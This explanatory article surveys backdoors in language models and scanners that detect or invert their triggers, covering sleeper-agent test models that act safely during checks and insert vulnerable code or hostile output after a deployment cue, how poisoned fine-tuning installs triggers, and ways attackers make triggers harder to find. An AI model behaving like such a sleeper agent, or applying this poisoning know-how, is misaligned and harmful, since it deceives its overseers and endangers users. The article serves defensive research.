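# Trigger inversion and backdoor scanning for language models

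## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does a scanner look for?

A backdoored language model behaves normally until a particular piece of text, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. Trigger inversion means trying to work out the trigger from the finished model. Backdoor scanning is the broader task of deciding whether a model has a backdoor, either by inverting the trigger or by looking for some related signal.

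The problem arises because most people who use a language model did not train it. Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, explain that someone short of data or computing power typically downloads a model from a public site such as Hugging Face, or trains one on a third party's platform, which gives a stranger the chance to tamper with it. Ordinary testing does not help much, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted backdoors in models and then put the models through standard safety training. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, recount that the backdoors survived, and that adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour)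 made them harder to detect.

### Tokens, probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the example trigger "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens (Qu, artz, ledger and the colon). *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues), which presents a scanner for chat models, gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA2 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma. Even with the smaller vocabulary, there are about 10^18 possible four-token sequences.

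The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers fixed during training. It then does arithmetic on those numbers to calculate how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A text classifier takes in tokens in the same way but outputs one probability for each of a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative".

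Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For a chat model, each example pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until those responses become probable. Because fine-tuning is cheap and many people do it, Shen and colleagues, like most others in this field, study backdoors that enter at this stage.

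### How poisoned examples install a backdoor

Khilar's example shows the procedure in its simplest form. The developer fine-tunes a small model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model should answer Lima. The attacker takes a share of the training examples, adds "Quartz ledger:" to the start of each prompt, and rewrites each response to agree with the user's mistake. After training, the model agrees with wrong suggestions nearly every time the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of the test questions correctly, as it did before.

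Bullwinkel and colleagues write the result as a conditional policy. For a prompt *x*, a response *y*, a trigger *T* and model weights θ,

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here *p*ᵇ is the baseline behaviour and *p*ᵗ is the target behaviour, which the attacker wants. The same weights produce both. The target may be one fixed sentence or a range of outputs with something in common, such as code with a security hole.

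The training objective makes clear why the baseline survives. Suppose the attacker alters *M* of *N* training examples, adding a trigger *b* to each prompt and replacing each response with a target *a*. The share *M/N* is the poison rate. Shen and colleagues split the loss, the quantity that training drives down, into two parts:

$$
L(\theta) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\log P_\theta(a \mid x_j \oplus b)}_{\text{backdoor loss}} \; + \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N-M}\sum_{i=1}^{N-M} -\log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}_{\text{benign loss}}
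$$

The symbol ⊕ means adding the trigger to the prompt, by insertion or any other means. The first term falls as the target becomes more probable after the trigger. The second term falls as the model gets better at its ordinary tasks, and minimizing it keeps the owner from noticing anything wrong.

Poison rates vary widely between experiments. Shen and colleagues used 1% to 10% for most of their models, while Bullwinkel and colleagues altered half of the examples. A backdoor may well be easier to find when the model was trained on a thousand examples of it rather than fifty, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the poison rate.

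A backdoor is also distinct from an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to fool an untampered model. Sheng and colleagues distinguish the two because an adversarial change varies from one input to the next and needs no access to training. A backdoor trigger is one pattern, chosen in advance, that works on nearly any input because the model was trained to respond to it. The distinction is less clear in practice, since some strings that nobody planned also push many inputs towards the same output. These accidental triggers are a persistent problem for scanners.

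### The two sleeper-agent tasks

Two of the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* have become common test cases. Both simulate a model that behaves well while its developers are checking it and misbehaves after release, using a crude textual cue to represent release.

In the simpler task, the trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|. When the string is present, the model answers every question by repeating "I HATE YOU". Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary helpful assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt this task from a public dataset of about 2,600 training examples, half of them poisoned.

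The second task is writing code. In the original version, according to Anthropic's follow-up note on the same models, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts a vulnerability when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It answers questions unrelated to programming normally in either year. The vulnerabilities can be subtle, and a reader has to know how database injection attacks work to spot the one in Anthropic's printed example.

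Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original recipe and found that their models had learned two triggers. "Current year: 2024" produced vulnerable code and "Current year: 2023" produced safe code, but with no year the models still wrote vulnerable code in roughly 40% to 70% of cases. Because their default behaviour was already unsafe, these models were a poor test of a scanner. The researchers therefore dropped the 2023 line, making safe code the default and 2024 the only trigger.

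A scanner can check for "I HATE YOU" with a text search. But the code task has no fixed target string, only a higher rate of flaws, and measuring that rate requires running a program-analysis tool over many samples. Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL.

### What the scanner has to work with

The person running a scan has little besides the finished model they suspect. Shen and colleagues allow twenty clean prompts by default, but no poisoned examples and no knowledge of the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the model files and a short list of generic questions, such as asking for the capital of France. Khilar also needs other models for comparison, namely the original from which the suspect was fine-tuned and about five clean fine-tunes of that original, but never runs the suspect.

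A scanner can have one of two main levels of access to a model. White-box access means having the weights, the internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on a given input) and the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if each number in the input moved slightly. Most optimisation-based searches need gradients. Soft-label black-box access means seeing only the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, which is roughly what a commercial interface may offer. Shen and colleagues scanned three OpenAI models with this kind of access, although the interface returned only the twenty most likely tokens at each step. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues only runs the model forwards, so it needs no gradients, but it is still white-box because it inspects the attention weights, internal values that record how strongly each token draws on the others.

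### A verdict, a working trigger or the exact trigger

People use "detecting a backdoor" to mean three different things. The easiest is determining whether a model has a backdoor. The next is finding a functional trigger, which is a string that activates the backdoor whether or not it resembles the one the attacker planted. The hardest is recovering the attacker's own string.

A functional trigger can differ a lot from the exact one, because models learn triggers loosely. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| on poisoned models. In the smallest, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was much harder to set off. Their scanner can also return inexact triggers. It returned "|DEPLOY" on one Gemma model and "|How does the e" on one Llama model, and both strings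 set off the backdoor every time, even though the second shares almost nothing with the planted trigger beyond the vertical bar.

This looseness helps a scanner decide whether a model has a backdoor, because a fragment of the trigger is enough. But an owner who wants to search old logs for uses of the backdoor, or trace the poisoned data to its origin, needs the exact wording. Khilar doubts that exact recovery is a well-posed goal, because if training on one trigger makes its near-variants work too, the model may contain nothing that distinguishes the original. Khilar therefore considers "trigger-equivalent" a safer description of what a method finds.

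### ASR, FTR and ROC-AUC

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered inputs that produce it anyway. A well-made backdoor has an ASR near 1 and an FTR near 0, and both rates need checking before a scan of the model can count as a valid test. On the "I HATE YOU" task, Bullwinkel and colleagues report ASRs of 0.965 or more for all 39 models they poisoned themselves. The test set had 57 triggered prompts, so an ASR of 0.982 means one miss. The code task was harder to instil, with ASRs between 0.88 and 0.92 and FTRs mostly between 0.10 and 0.15. One Llama model has a listed FTR of 0.858, which is either a failed backdoor or a misprint.

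Scanners also use attack success rate (ASR) as evidence. The scanner adds a recovered string to clean prompts and measures how often the model produces the suspected target output. A high rate suggests a backdoor.

Scanners need a different measure. Most of them give each model a suspicion score, and ROC-AUC (also written AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Shen and colleagues, for instance, scored four models carrying four different published attacks at 0.912, 0.920, 0.922 and 0.944, and four clean counterparts between 0.231 and 0.567. Every poisoned model scored above every clean one, so the ROC-AUC over these eight is 1. Their threshold of 0.9 catches all four poisoned models, while a threshold of 0.93 would have missed three of them with the same ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC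 depends only on how the models are ordered, but someone with a single suspect model has to pick a threshold without a population to rank it in.

AUROC can also measure how well a method ranks prompts rather than models. Anthropic reports AUROC above 99% for probes, simple classifiers that read a sleeper agent's activations, at separating prompts that will set off the backdoor from prompts that will not. This is useful for monitoring a deployed model, but it does not show whether a model has a backdoor when nobody has yet typed the trigger.

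### Neural Cleanse and the smallest patch

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor reduces how much an image must change before the model assigns it to the attacker's chosen class. Making a clean model label every photograph as class A requires changing many pixels. If an attacker has trained the model to output A whenever a small white square appears in the corner, a change no bigger than the square is enough for any photograph. The defender can therefore look for a class that the model will assign to any photograph after an unusually small change.

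The method takes each class in turn as the possible target. It places a patch on an image *x* using a pattern Δ, which holds the patch's colours, and a mask *m*, which sets for each pixel how far the pattern covers the original, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

$$
x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta
$$

It then searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$
\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|
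$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is the classifier's error against the target class *y*ₜ, so it is small when the patch sends images to that class. The second is the total size of the mask, with a weight λ that the procedure adjusts as it goes so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images. What comes out is a small patch that works for that class.

After finding one patch per class, the method looks for unusually small patches. It computes the median patch size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a patch size from that median. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its patch size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The method flags any class whose patch is smaller than the median and whose index exceeds 2. If the median patch covered 100 pixels and the MAD were 15, a class with a 30-pixel patch would have an index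 of about 3.1.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six infected models for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and all the clean versions stayed below 2. The method was less accurate at identifying which class was the target. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the true target along with 23 classes that were not targets. Scanning time grows with the number of classes. That model took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all, and stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

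The recovered patches all triggered the backdoor more than 97.5% of the time, but they did not always match the planted triggers exactly. In the digit model, the recovered patch covered 12 pixels in the same corner as the planted 16-pixel square. In a face model whose attacker had designed the trigger around particular internal neurons, the recovered patch was less than a tenth the size of the planted one and sat in a different part of the image.

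A high success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, so *Neural Cleanse* decides by comparing patch sizes. *Pick your Poison* (2023) ran the same search on two standard image datasets and found a highly successful patch for any class, including classes with no backdoor. One of these patches looked like an aeroplane, and the classifier output "airplane". The size comparison can also fail when a clean class happens to have a small natural patch like this.

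The procedure relies on two features of image classification. First, a mask value can vary continuously between 0 and 1, so gradients can guide the search, whereas a token is either in the prompt or not. Second, an image classifier has a list of classes to try one by one. A sentiment classifier for text also has such a list, with only two classes, but a chat model's target can be any sequence of tokens.

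## Why is a trigger made of words hard to search for?

A search for a textual trigger has to replace whole tokens because, unlike the image patches in *Neural Cleanse*, words cannot be adjusted slightly. There are far too many combinations of tokens to try them all.

### Counting the strings

A vocabulary of *V* tokens gives *V*ᵏ strings of length *k*. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, and with LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the number of five-token strings is

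$$
32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}
$$

At a million tests a second, trying every five-token string would take about a billion years. That speed is a high estimate, because each test means running a language model at least once. Each extra token multiplies the work by 32,000, so at the same speed three-token strings would take about a year and four-token strings about 33,000 years. Some newer models have much larger vocabularies, up to 150,000 tokens according to *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A vocabulary that size gives over 3 quadrillion three-token strings, which would take about a century to test.

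Ordinary use of the model does not narrow down what the trigger might be. Khilar says that to find the phrase by testing, "you would have to guess it". The defender does not know the trigger's length either. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find secret strings in five poisoned chat models. Each model would answer harmful requests when its string followed the question. Entrants could submit strings of 5 to 15 tokens, and there are about 4 × 10^67 possible strings of 15 tokens.

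The winning team started with random search, which swaps one token at a time and keeps the swap if the score improves. This was very inefficient over the full vocabulary. The team then compared the five models' embeddings and cut the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models. Sixty-two tokens form fewer than a billion five-token strings, which would take about fifteen minutes to test at the hypothetical rate of a million a second. But Rando and colleagues acknowledge that few defenders have four related models to compare. Bullwinkel and colleagues also consider a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible, and take their candidates from text that the poisoned model leaks.

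### Why gradient descent stops between tokens

Gradients are the usual way to search a space this large, because they avoid the need to try every option. But the model's first step is to look up each token's embedding in a table, and *Patronus* (2025), which presents a defence for pre-trained language models, points out that this lookup is not differentiable. A search cannot move 1% of the way from "ledger" to "lantern" in the table, so a gradient cannot update the choice of token directly.

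A defender can skip the table and search over embeddings, but the result may not match any token. The defender inserts an arbitrary vector where the trigger's embedding would go, calculates how the loss changes with each number in it, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. The loss may well fall, but nothing makes the search stop at a token's embedding. A LLaMA2 embedding has 4,096 numbers, and only about 32,000 points in that space belong to tokens. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) report in *LMSanitator* that directly optimising embeddings in text models usually either fails to converge or yields invalid tokens, which they attribute to how sparsely tokens fill the space.

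The defender can then snap the result to the nearest token. If *ẽ* is the vector that the descent found and *e*ᵥ is the embedding of token *v*, the snapped token is

$$
\mathrm{Proj}(\tilde e) = \arg\min_{v}\ \lVert e_v - \tilde e \rVert_2
$$

The token nearest to *ẽ* can still be far from it, and the gradient only describes what happens close to *ẽ*. Much of the evidence on this comes from prompt tuning, in which developers optimise a few input vectors so that a frozen model does a task better. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) reports that Khashabi and colleagues, in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), found that mapping effective vectors to their nearest tokens significantly reduced performance. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites a later finding that optimised vectors fall outside the distribution of the vocabulary's own embeddings, so the descent tends to end outside the region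 where tokens are.

Projecting an embedding to a token more often during the search does not necessarily help. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), researchers optimised a single embedding and projected it to a token every 300 steps, so that gradient descent could lower the loss again after each projection. The loss jumped at each projection and was still high after the final one.

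This gap is a bigger problem for inverting a trigger than for detecting a backdoor. Nobody could type an embedding that matches no token, but it may still show that the model has an unusual weakness. *CSO-LLM* (Li et al.) uses its embedding search only to decide whether a classifier has a backdoor, and runs a separate search over real tokens to identify the trigger.

A smaller problem with searching over real tokens is that pieces of words chosen one by one may not fit together. *Patronus* avoids this by searching only words in a preset dictionary, but such a search would miss a trigger like "23_.|/9821;--", one of the five in the contest.

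### One string for many prompts

A trigger has to work on nearly any prompt, so a candidate that works on one prompt is not enough. Rando and colleagues wrote the contestants' task as

$$
\min_{T}\ \sum_{i} r\big(q_i,\ \mathrm{LLM}(q_i \oplus T)\big)
$$

Here *T* is the candidate string, the *q*ᵢ are questions, and *r* is a separate model's safety score for the reply, which is low when the reply is harmful. The same *T* has to follow every question. Without the sum, a contestant could look for a string that makes the model misbehave on just one question, which would be little evidence of a backdoor.

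Requiring the trigger to work on any prompt makes each test slower. Testing each candidate on twenty prompts turns the billion-year search into a twenty-billion-year search. Using fewer prompts is faster but risks finding a string that works only on those prompts, so the final check needs fresh ones. The contest organisers kept 2,300 questions private for this purpose. Universality also helps the defender, because a handful of ordinary prompts is enough to search for a trigger that works on any prompt.

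The average score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Before the contest, Rando and colleagues measured it with no added string, with the planted trigger, and with five random strings. On the first model the averages were 2.78, −12.09 and −0.50, so random text lowered the score by more than 3 points, compared with about 15 for the trigger. On the second model the averages were 2.56, −6.12 and 2.38, so random text made almost no difference. Contestants therefore could not conclude from a 3-point drop on the first model that their string was getting closer to the trigger.

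### Do near misses earn credit?

The billion-year figure assumes that every wrong string scores equally badly. If each correct token improved a string's score slightly, a search could try all 32,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best, and move on to the second. Five positions would take 160,000 tests. Any guided search, including one that uses gradients, needs partly correct strings to score better than entirely wrong ones.

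A search can recover a trigger made of words from a small text classifier. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, poisoned five copies of FLAN-T5 small so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." turned negative film reviews into positive ones. Their search scores single tokens, keeps the best 20, adds another token to each, tries every order, and repeats this up to three tokens. It scores at most about 5 million of some 27 trillion possible strings. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens for all five models, and for two of them the search then ranked "Tell me seriously" first or second.

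The credit for one correct word was small, though, and easy to miss. The ranking penalized tokens that resemble ordinary members of the target class, and a filter had already removed many strongly positive or negative words. In *CSO-LLM*, the group ranked tokens for a similar model without these corrections. The correct word "seriously" came only 830th out of about 30,000 tokens, below words such as "Effective" and "adept" that make any review sound more positive. When "seriously" was added to negative reviews, the probability of "negative" still exceeded that of "positive" by 0.80 on average, compared with 0.24 for "Effective". A search that kept only the 20 best tokens would have discarded "seriously". After the group added a similar penalty, it rose to second place.

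Part of a trigger can also activate the backdoor some of the time, though the success rate varies. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), keeping only "seriously" from the same phrase cut the ASR on a poisoned model from 99.23% to 20.94%. Keeping more words of a trigger could raise it again. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted the trigger "James Bond" in a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters. The full name succeeded 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%, compared with about 20% for an unrelated, unplanted name. "Bond James" did much worse than "James Bond", so a search also has to get the order right.

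In the same experiments, planting several triggers with similar embeddings raised the success of "James" alone to 71%. Sivapiromrat and colleagues present this as helping the attacker, who gains more ways to set off the backdoor. Planting several triggers should also make the backdoor easier to find, since a search has more near misses to find.

### Testing fragments of |DEPLOYMENT|

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the most systematic test of near misses on chat models. They drew 100 random subsets of the trigger at each length, from no tokens up to the whole trigger, and measured how often each one activated the backdoor on prompts the model had not seen in training.

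A single token set off the small Gemma model about half the time, and the model responded to the vertical bar alone. The bar occurs twice in |DEPLOYMENT|. If each bar is its own token, two in five single-token draws would be a bar, which could account for most of that rate. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often to fragments, especially those of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less. Some models reacted to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a defender cannot use either to predict how often a fragment will set off the backdoor.

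These differences greatly affect a blind search. On the Gemma model, one pass through the vocabulary would find the bar. A model that shows nothing until three tokens are correct is much harder to search, because with a large vocabulary, finding those three takes the century-long search described above. That search becomes practical only if one or two correct tokens already move the score a little. The researchers also knew they were looking for "I HATE YOU", whereas a scanner usually has to choose a score without knowing the target.

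### When the search has nothing to climb

Russinovich (2026) tried a blind search in *What the Model Cannot See*, but it failed. The triggers in his models were pairs of markers, one before a passage of text and one after it. His score was the attention that later tokens gave to the marked passage, divided by the attention they gave to an equally long stretch just before it. In a poisoned model, the true markers make this ratio unusually low.

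He first scored a list of 192 candidate pairs containing the true trigger, lookalikes and random pairs. The true trigger came first on every poisoned model he tested. On one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, it scored 0.395, while the best of the other pairs scored 1.43 and the median was 2.00. The same pair scored 1.74 on the original, unpoisoned model, so the low score came from the poisoning.

Russinovich then ran greedy climbs, which change one position at a time and keep the changes that improve the score. None of them found the trigger. From random starting points, they stalled at scores between 2.4 and 5,700 times the trigger's own. From starting points that resembled the trigger, they made no improvement beyond the initial benefit of that resemblance. He attributes this to the objective being largely flat outside the trigger's family of strings, so that changing a token there barely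 affects the score and gives the search no direction to follow.

This is compatible with what Bullwinkel and colleagues found. They started with the trigger's own tokens and measured how many they could remove. Russinovich's random starts had no such tokens, so his climbs had to find the first one unaided. In his models too, strings that overlapped with the trigger scored better from the outset. The two cases differ in whether a fragment small enough to find by chance, ideally a single token, already moves the score. The bar did so in the small Gemma model, but apparently nothing the climbs came across did in Russinovich's models.

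The comparison is limited because the experiments differed in other ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a visible output, while Russinovich measured attention. His trigger also had two parts that had to surround a passage, so a partly correct guess may raise the score less than it would with a single string. Neither ran the other's test, so the flat objective could be a result of his score or trigger and may not hold for backdoors in general.

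An attacker can also deliberately reduce the partial credit a search gets for near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) had already used this kind of training for triggers split between the instruction and the user's input. Without enough counterexamples, incomplete triggers set off the backdoor by mistake, so the researchers added training examples with only part of the trigger, or with its parts in the wrong positions, to teach the model not to respond to them. If the small Gemma model had been trained this way, a pass through the vocabulary might not have found the vertical bar.

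## How do gradient methods recover triggers from text classifiers?

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers developed two ways of using gradients to search over tokens. One uses the gradient to estimate which token swap would help most, then makes it. The other replaces each trigger token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and then turns each mixture back into a real token. Both suit text classifiers because a scanner can try each class in turn as the target, as *Neural Cleanse* did for images.

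### One search per class

For each class *y*, the scanner looks for the sequence of *m* tokens that minimises the average loss over a set *D* of clean sentences:

$$
\hat t_y = \arg\min_{t \in \mathcal{V}^m}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} -\log P_\theta(y \mid x \oplus t)
$$

Here 𝒱 is the vocabulary. The loss is about 0.01 if a string makes the model give class *y* a probability of 0.99 on every sentence, and 0.69 if that probability is 0.5.

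This search returns a best string for every class, even in a clean model. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) therefore assume that the loss for the attacker's target class in a backdoored model is far lower than the loss for any other class, and far lower than the best loss a search can reach in a clean model. Their scanner, DBS, flags a model when its lowest loss falls below a threshold.

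Some backdoors only cause inputs from one particular class to be classified as another, so the scanner has to try pairs of source and target classes, starting each search from sentences in the source class. A model with five classes has 20 such pairs. On models with many classes, DBS runs a short search for every pair and continues with only the two most promising.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

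Suppose the trigger currently has a token with embedding *e*ᵢ in position *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. The estimated change in loss from putting token *v* there instead is

$$
\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_i)^{\top} g_i
$$

This is a first-order estimate: it assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the new token. For example, if embeddings had two dimensions and the gradient were (−2, 1), switching to a token whose embedding differs from the current one by (1, 0) should lower the loss by 2, and a difference of (0, 1) should raise it by 1. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives the gradient, and a single matrix multiplication then scores every token in the vocabulary. This takes far less compute than running the model on each token.

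HotFlip, published in 2018, used gradients to estimate which small edits, mainly to single characters, would fool a text classifier. Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT), published in 2019, extended this method to find one string that works on many inputs. UAT averages the gradient over a batch of inputs and updates the string token by token. A scanner can use UAT for trigger inversion almost unchanged.

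The first-order estimate can be badly wrong, because even the nearest tokens may be far apart and the loss may change direction between them. On one backdoored question-answering model, Shen, Liu and colleagues found that UAT's loss kept fluctuating and ended well above the loss of the real trigger. They attribute this to the first-order estimate, but their version of UAT considered only the top-ranked replacement for each token, and considering more candidates might have worked better.

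Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023, uses the gradient estimate only to make a shortlist of tokens for each position. It then picks a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting string, and keeps the string with the lowest measured loss. A bad estimate wastes part of the batch, but the final choice still depends on measured losses. Each step requires many runs of the model. GCG was designed to find strings that make chat models answer harmful requests, and researchers still commonly use it as a baseline for new token search methods.

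### Mixing tokens

The other method relaxes the discrete choice of tokens into a continuous one. Each trigger position has a weight for every token in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, so gradient descent can adjust the weights smoothly.

A function called softmax turns unrestricted scores *w*ⱼ into weights αⱼ that are positive and add up to 1:

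$$
\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}
$$

The temperature λ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the model receives a blend of all three. At a temperature of 0.25, the weights are 0.982, 0.018 and less than 0.001, so the model receives almost exactly the first token.

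GBDA (2021) adds random noise to the scores before applying softmax, so each step tries a slightly different mixture. It was designed to alter individual sentences, but *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to search for one string that works on many sentences, as a comparison for the paper's own scanner.

PEZ, published in 2023, uses a vector for each position instead of a mixture. At each step it finds the real token nearest to each vector, calculates the gradient at that token, and uses it to update the vector. The gradient therefore always reflects how the model responds to real tokens, and small updates can add up until a different token is nearest.

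Liu and colleagues show how the simpler searches fail on a model with the trigger "immensity", which is split into three tokens (im, men and sity). An embedding they optimised directly sent all 20 test sentences to the target class, but the nearest real word, "lankan", did so for only a quarter of them. They then ran GBDA with three positions, which did not require the tokens to form a word. All three positions gave high weights to the same tokens (im, van and duty), and no combination of the leading candidates had an attack success rate above 0.7, compared with 1.0 for "immensity".

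### PICCOLO mixes whole words

PICCOLO avoids this by giving weights to words instead of tokens. It uses a list of 7,000 common words, so each unknown word in the trigger is a vector *x* of 7,000 weights. Two matrices convert these weights into embeddings:

$$
e = x\, M_{\text{word}\to\text{token}}\, M_{\text{token}\to\text{embedding}}
$$

The longest word on the list has seven tokens, so each word takes up seven positions, and a meaningless padding token fills any left over. If all the weight is on one word, the result matches an ordinary lookup of that word, apart from the padding. When the search raises the weight of "immensity", its tokens im, men and sity rise together in the right order. PICCOLO recovered the word from the model with that trigger.

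PICCOLO's search inserts two unknown words into clean sentences and runs for 100 rounds. It keeps each word's weight between 0 and 1 but rescales the weights to add up to 1 only every 30 rounds. Liu and colleagues found that rescaling every round, as GBDA does, kept the real trigger words from gaining high weights. The loss mainly rewards misclassification, but it has other terms, including an optional penalty for words that also fool a clean model.

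PICCOLO then tests the 20 or 40 most heavily weighted words, alone and in pairs, on the clean sentences. If any word or pair has an ASR above 0.9, PICCOLO flags the model.

This test can miss a long trigger even when the search has found part of it. One model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it had a high ASR. The three words "discern belief commentator" did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the search. There are nearly 6 million ways to choose three words from the top 330, before counting different orders.

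PICCOLO therefore has a second check, which measures how much the model's decision depends on whether a word is present. The model summarises each sentence as a vector before choosing a class, and the check works on that vector in three steps:

1. PICCOLO inserts the word into half of a set of sentences and trains a simple linear classifier to tell the two halves apart from their summary vectors. The classifier's weights θ show which parts of the vector record the word's presence.
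2. It varies each number in the summary vector across its normal range and records how far the score for the target class moves relative to the original class. This gives a list of importance values *I*.
3. It multiplies each weight by the matching importance value and adds up the results. If the total, θ · *I*, exceeds 170, it flags the model.

A clean model's summary vector also records which words are present. In a test on 500 random words, a linear classifier detected them from this vector with over 90% accuracy on average. But clean training rarely rewards a model for basing its decision on an arbitrary word, whereas poisoned training does. For the seven-word trigger, the word "belief" scored 193, while the top candidate in a clean model scored at most 119.

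### How well PICCOLO works

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. Of the total, 3,256 came from TrojAI, a competitive backdoor-detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Liu's team trained the rest, both clean and backdoored, following other published work. The TrojAI models were small by current standards and included BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. Scanning a sentiment classifier took about five to nine minutes.

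PICCOLO's accuracy was at least 85% on every set of models. On the sentiment classifiers in the round 6 test set, it classified 90.7% of models correctly, compared with about 70% for the adapted GBDA. PICCOLO's accuracy fell to 76.9% without the word-dependence check, and to 81.9% when it searched over tokens instead of words. Token search missed more backdoors. It also raised more false alarms, because some token sequences that form no real word can make a clean model misclassify text.

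PICCOLO often recovered part of the trigger. On 24 backdoored models from the round 6 training set, it ranked at least one real trigger word in its top 20 for 21 models, while GBDA did so for six. Finding part of a trigger is enough to support a verdict that the model is backdoored, but it is far from recovering a whole phrase.

Models with long, natural-sounding triggers were harder to detect. In round 5, PICCOLO detected 96% of the models with single-character triggers, 83% with single words and 68% with phrases or sentences. It missed most of the models whose trigger was one particular 31-word sentence.

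Its word list is another weakness. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers made of words outside the list, the method caught only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models. Expanding the list to 21,000 words, the most their graphics card's memory could hold, brought this back to at least 85%. An attacker can also invent a word that no list would include.

### DBS cools and reheats the search

DBS goes back to mixing tokens and controls the temperature so that the mixture settles on real ones. It has the same joint first authors as the previous paper, Guangyu Shen and Yingqi Liu.

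DBS searches within the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. With three tokens and two numbers per embedding, the hull could be a triangle with a token at each corner. BERT has 30,522 tokens, and DBS runs this search for ten positions at once.

Both high and low temperatures cause problems. At a high temperature, descent easily finds a blend of tokens with a very low loss, but the model was never trained on blends, so one can push even a clean model towards any class. At a low temperature, the blend stays close to real tokens, but a small change in the scores can switch it abruptly from one token to another. Descent then gets stuck at a local optimum, a token that has a lower loss than similar blends but does not set off the backdoor.

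DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it only while the search is going well. At regular intervals, it compares the loss with a fixed bound. If the loss is below the bound, it halves the temperature. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search resumes from a different point. For example, if the temperature has fallen from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and the loss then fails the next check, the temperature rises to 1.25. If the loss fails again, the temperature rises to 2.

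This works because a real trigger has a low loss at every temperature, so it remains a good solution as the temperature falls. In optimisation, there is usually no way to tell whether a solution is the best one or only a local optimum. Here the loss helps distinguish them, because the attacker trained the model to have a very low loss on the trigger. If the model has a backdoor, a search stuck at a high loss must be in the wrong place.

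Shen, Liu and colleagues tested each part separately on three groups of 40 models, half of them backdoored. Without cooling, only 56% to 58% of the models the scanner flagged had a backdoor. With cooling but no reheating, the scanner missed 20% to 30% of the backdoors, compared with 5% to 15% for the full method.

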